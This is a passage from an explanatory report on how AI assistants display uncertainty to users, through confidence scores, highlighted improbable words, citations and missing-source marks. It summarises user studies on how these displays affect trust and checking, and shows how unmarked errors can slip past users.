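A single score is easy to display but hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident about the keyboards, 70% about the year and 40% about Smith. If its errors are unrelated, the chance that the whole sentence is right is about 27%. On average, 68% of its claims would be right, and only one of the three has a good source. An interface could present any of these three figures as the reply's "confidence".

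Users also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who regularly used AI. Some took the percentage as the chance that the reply was correct, and others as the share of the reply that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant that the assistant had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

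In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues compared confidence labels, percentages, source labels and other indicators on replies about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators slightly changed people's first impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. People who never find out whether a reply was right have only their first impression.

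### Highlighting what the model found improbable

The simplest way to choose which words to highlight is to use the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested this with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). Each programmer completed three coding tasks, starting from flawed drafts by OpenAI's Codex model. One draft had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given low probabilities, and one had highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. Across the tasks, the two methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

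| Highlights | Average time, with a 10-minute limit | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens that programmers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38% | – |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30% | 26% |
| Likely edits | 8.61 minutes | 50% | 65% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on code they were likely to edit than with highlights on low-probability tokens, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The low-probability highlights often fell on harmless choices, such as the name of a new variable. In the same way, "Paris" can look doubtful because the model might equally have written "It's Paris".

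To highlight likely edits, the researchers used corrections that six other programmers had already made to each draft, and marked the tokens that at least four of them had changed. An assistant answering a new question has no such corrections to draw on. Even with them, the highlights were incomplete. In one task, the only highlight was on an unwanted "0". Deleting it made the code pass every test, but the code still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover.

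Probabilities are more useful when the highlighted word is the fact in question. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 120 people use a search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain text. A second group saw any measurement that the model gave a probability of 50% or less in red. A third saw those measurements in red and the others in green.

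On two routine comparisons, all three groups did well. On a third, the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. There, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red alone and 58% of those who saw both colours. Many who saw colours asked the tool again after seeing a figure marked in red, while those who saw no colours usually accepted its first answer.

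These results show how people behave when the confidence signal is mostly accurate. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third comparison, so its right answers had high confidence and its mistakes usually had low confidence. If a model had given the seats-up figure with high confidence, the same error would have appeared in green.

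Highlighting can also make people lose interest in a reply. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults AI-written answers from Google to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Orange highlights on low-confidence text lowered trust, but by less when high-confidence text was also highlighted in green. People who saw highlights also clicked on fewer results and spent less time on the answer than those who saw none. Highlighting may have increased checking in the car study and reduced it here because participants in the car study had to choose a car and could ask again, while these participants only had to rate what they read.

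### Marking words, reasoning steps or the whole answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared uncertainty marks at three levels of detail. Its 192 participants were given eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in an answer or search Google before choosing their own answer.

A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. Another quarter saw a bar showing uncertainty about the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the answer with improbable words shaded in red.

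| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading words made people accept more of the assistant's right answers but also more of its wrong ones (see table), and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People may have accepted more wrong answers because most words in an answer have little or no shading, so a wrong answer with a few red words can look mostly sound.

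The diagram made people check less but didn't change how often they agreed. With it, they opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched on 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. The size of the drop in link use is uncertain, because the paper also reports that with the diagram, people opened links for 12% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which can't average 32%.

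The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail either, because the shading came from token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram came from the model's stated confidence. The researchers deliberately left the signals uncalibrated, as they often are in real products, so better signals might have helped people more. The questions were also hard enough that checking didn't always work. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

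### Citations that raise trust without support

A link lets users check a claim, which a red highlight doesn't, but it can also make the claim look as though somebody has already checked it. In Li and Aral's experiment, invalid or made-up references raised people's trust in an answer as much as valid ones did.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some participants got random links taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, perhaps because a link to an unrelated subject is easier to recognise than a plausible address that leads nowhere.

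Participants could see a citation's address by moving the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers. When they looked at random citations, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. People who looked may already have been more doubtful, so this doesn't prove that looking lowered their trust. But it fits the idea that irrelevant citations raise trust mostly when nobody checks them.

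Even a relevant citation may have played no part in producing the answer. In this experiment, the researchers found the "valid" links by searching the web after the chatbot had finished writing. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes more generally that a citation doesn't guarantee that the document influenced the statement beside it. The woman asking about the organ mainly needs to know whether the page supports the claim, so the link should take her to the relevant passage.

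*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of showing such support. Participants judged whether details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles were correct, and about 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had a model's explanation of the answer. People with the paragraphs were faster than people with the full article and about as accurate. Explanations also saved time, but people who read them caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a neutral assessment of the answer might do less harm. They suggest that the full article may still be better for complicated details.

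Citations can help people tell right claims from wrong ones if the evidence is easy to inspect. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a data analysis chatbot linked each claim to the steps and results behind it, which users could read in a floating window. People who got these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who got no explanation.

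Highlights that point to supporting facts are less reliable. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers in which highlights linked statements to facts in the question. They spent nearly 25% less time per answer than students who saw no highlights, but the highlights tended to make them believe an answer was right.

### Marks for missing, foreign and outdated sources

A program can mark unsourced claims without estimating the model's confidence. Labelling a source as weak is harder, because a person or a model has to judge whether the passage states the claim and whether the site is reliable. Mistakes in that judgement can hide a warning the user needs. For example, if an assistant cites a parish website for three claims about a church organ just because the site mentions the organ, none of the claims will be marked as unsourced.

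A statement marked "no source found" may still be true. A model can correctly name the capital of France without looking it up. If an assistant marked every such statement, users would soon ignore the marks. It could mark only specific details such as names, dates and amounts, but some false general statements would then go unmarked.

A notice about language or date can use information the software already has about a page. The Hindi answer about Indian sailors could have included a notice, in Hindi, that its figure came from an English-language site. An answer naming Francis as Pope could have shown that its source dated from before his death. The notice has to give the date of the information rather than of the page's last update, because a site may change a page's layout and leave a five-year-old fact in place.

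None of the experiments above tested a missing-source mark or a notice of this kind. There is evidence that citations raise trust, so a clearly marked missing source could plausibly lower it, but a company would have to test whether its users notice the mark and what they do next.

### Errors that have no mark

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It marks 60% of the false claims as doubtful, but also marks 90 true ones. Of the 150 marked claims, 40% are false. Among the 850 unmarked claims, 40 are false, or about one in 21. An unmarked claim is therefore more likely to be true than an average one, but readers still can't assume it is.

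The marks' effect on users depends on how much they would have checked without them. The table assumes that users check every marked claim and that checking a claim always reveals any error in it.

| User | Errors missed without marks | Errors missed with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Used to check 10% of claims, now checks no unmarked ones | 90 | 40 |
| Used to check 80% of claims, now checks no unmarked ones | 20 | 40 |
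| Used to check 80% of claims, still checks 80% of unmarked ones | 20 | 8 |

The first user gains a great deal. The second does far less work, 150 checks instead of 800, but misses twice as many errors. In general, if marks catch a share *c* of the errors, and someone checks a share *m* of marked claims and *u* of unmarked ones, she finds

*cm* + (1 − *c*)*u*

of the errors. If she checks every marked claim and nothing else, this is 60%, so the marks leave her worse off if she used to check more than 60% of claims. If she checks only half of the marked claims, the break-even point falls to 30%.

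People's checking habits fall on both sides of such limits. Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues looked at the citations for about 10% of answers, so users like them would probably benefit. In the medical experiment, participants who saw no marks opened a link for 56% of questions, which is close to the break-even point. Users who check most claims may well be those for whom a mistake would be serious.

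The 40 missed errors are also the hardest to suspect. Marks based on disagreement between repeated answers miss consistent errors, such as naming Smith every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring separate parts of a reply, warns about this case. A user who sees some highlighted text may reasonably infer that the system has checked the rest.

Users of U-Lens noticed this risk themselves. The system finds doubtful passages in a long answer, ranks them and explains what might be wrong with each. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people prepared AI-written answers for a teammate, with only five checks allowed per answer. Each person used U-Lens for one answer and a simpler display for another. The simpler display labelled the support for every sentence as low, medium or high.

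With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with the simpler display. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Both displays used the same score for single passages, so much of the improvement probably came from narrowing a doubtful sentence to a specific detail and ranking the results. U-Lens also looked for contradictions within and between sentences, which the simpler display didn't. People judged 72.5% of the checked passages correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

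Readers can waste fewer checks and still miss as many errors. Thirteen participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would otherwise have accepted, but six worried that it might fragment their reading or weaken their grasp of the whole answer. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time looking for problems the system might have missed, which is safer but loses some of the time saved.

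*SpanUQ* recommends telling users that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and avoiding designs that imply somebody has verified the unmarked text. In the organ example, this would rule out putting a green tick beside "John Smith" just because the model was confident. An assistant could instead label every important claim, using "not checked" if it hasn't looked for a source, so that users don't have to guess what a missing label means.

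A company can measure the remaining risk by including unmarked false claims in its user test. If people who see the marks find fewer of these claims than people who see the same answers without marks, the company should weigh that loss against the extra errors the first group finds in marked text.
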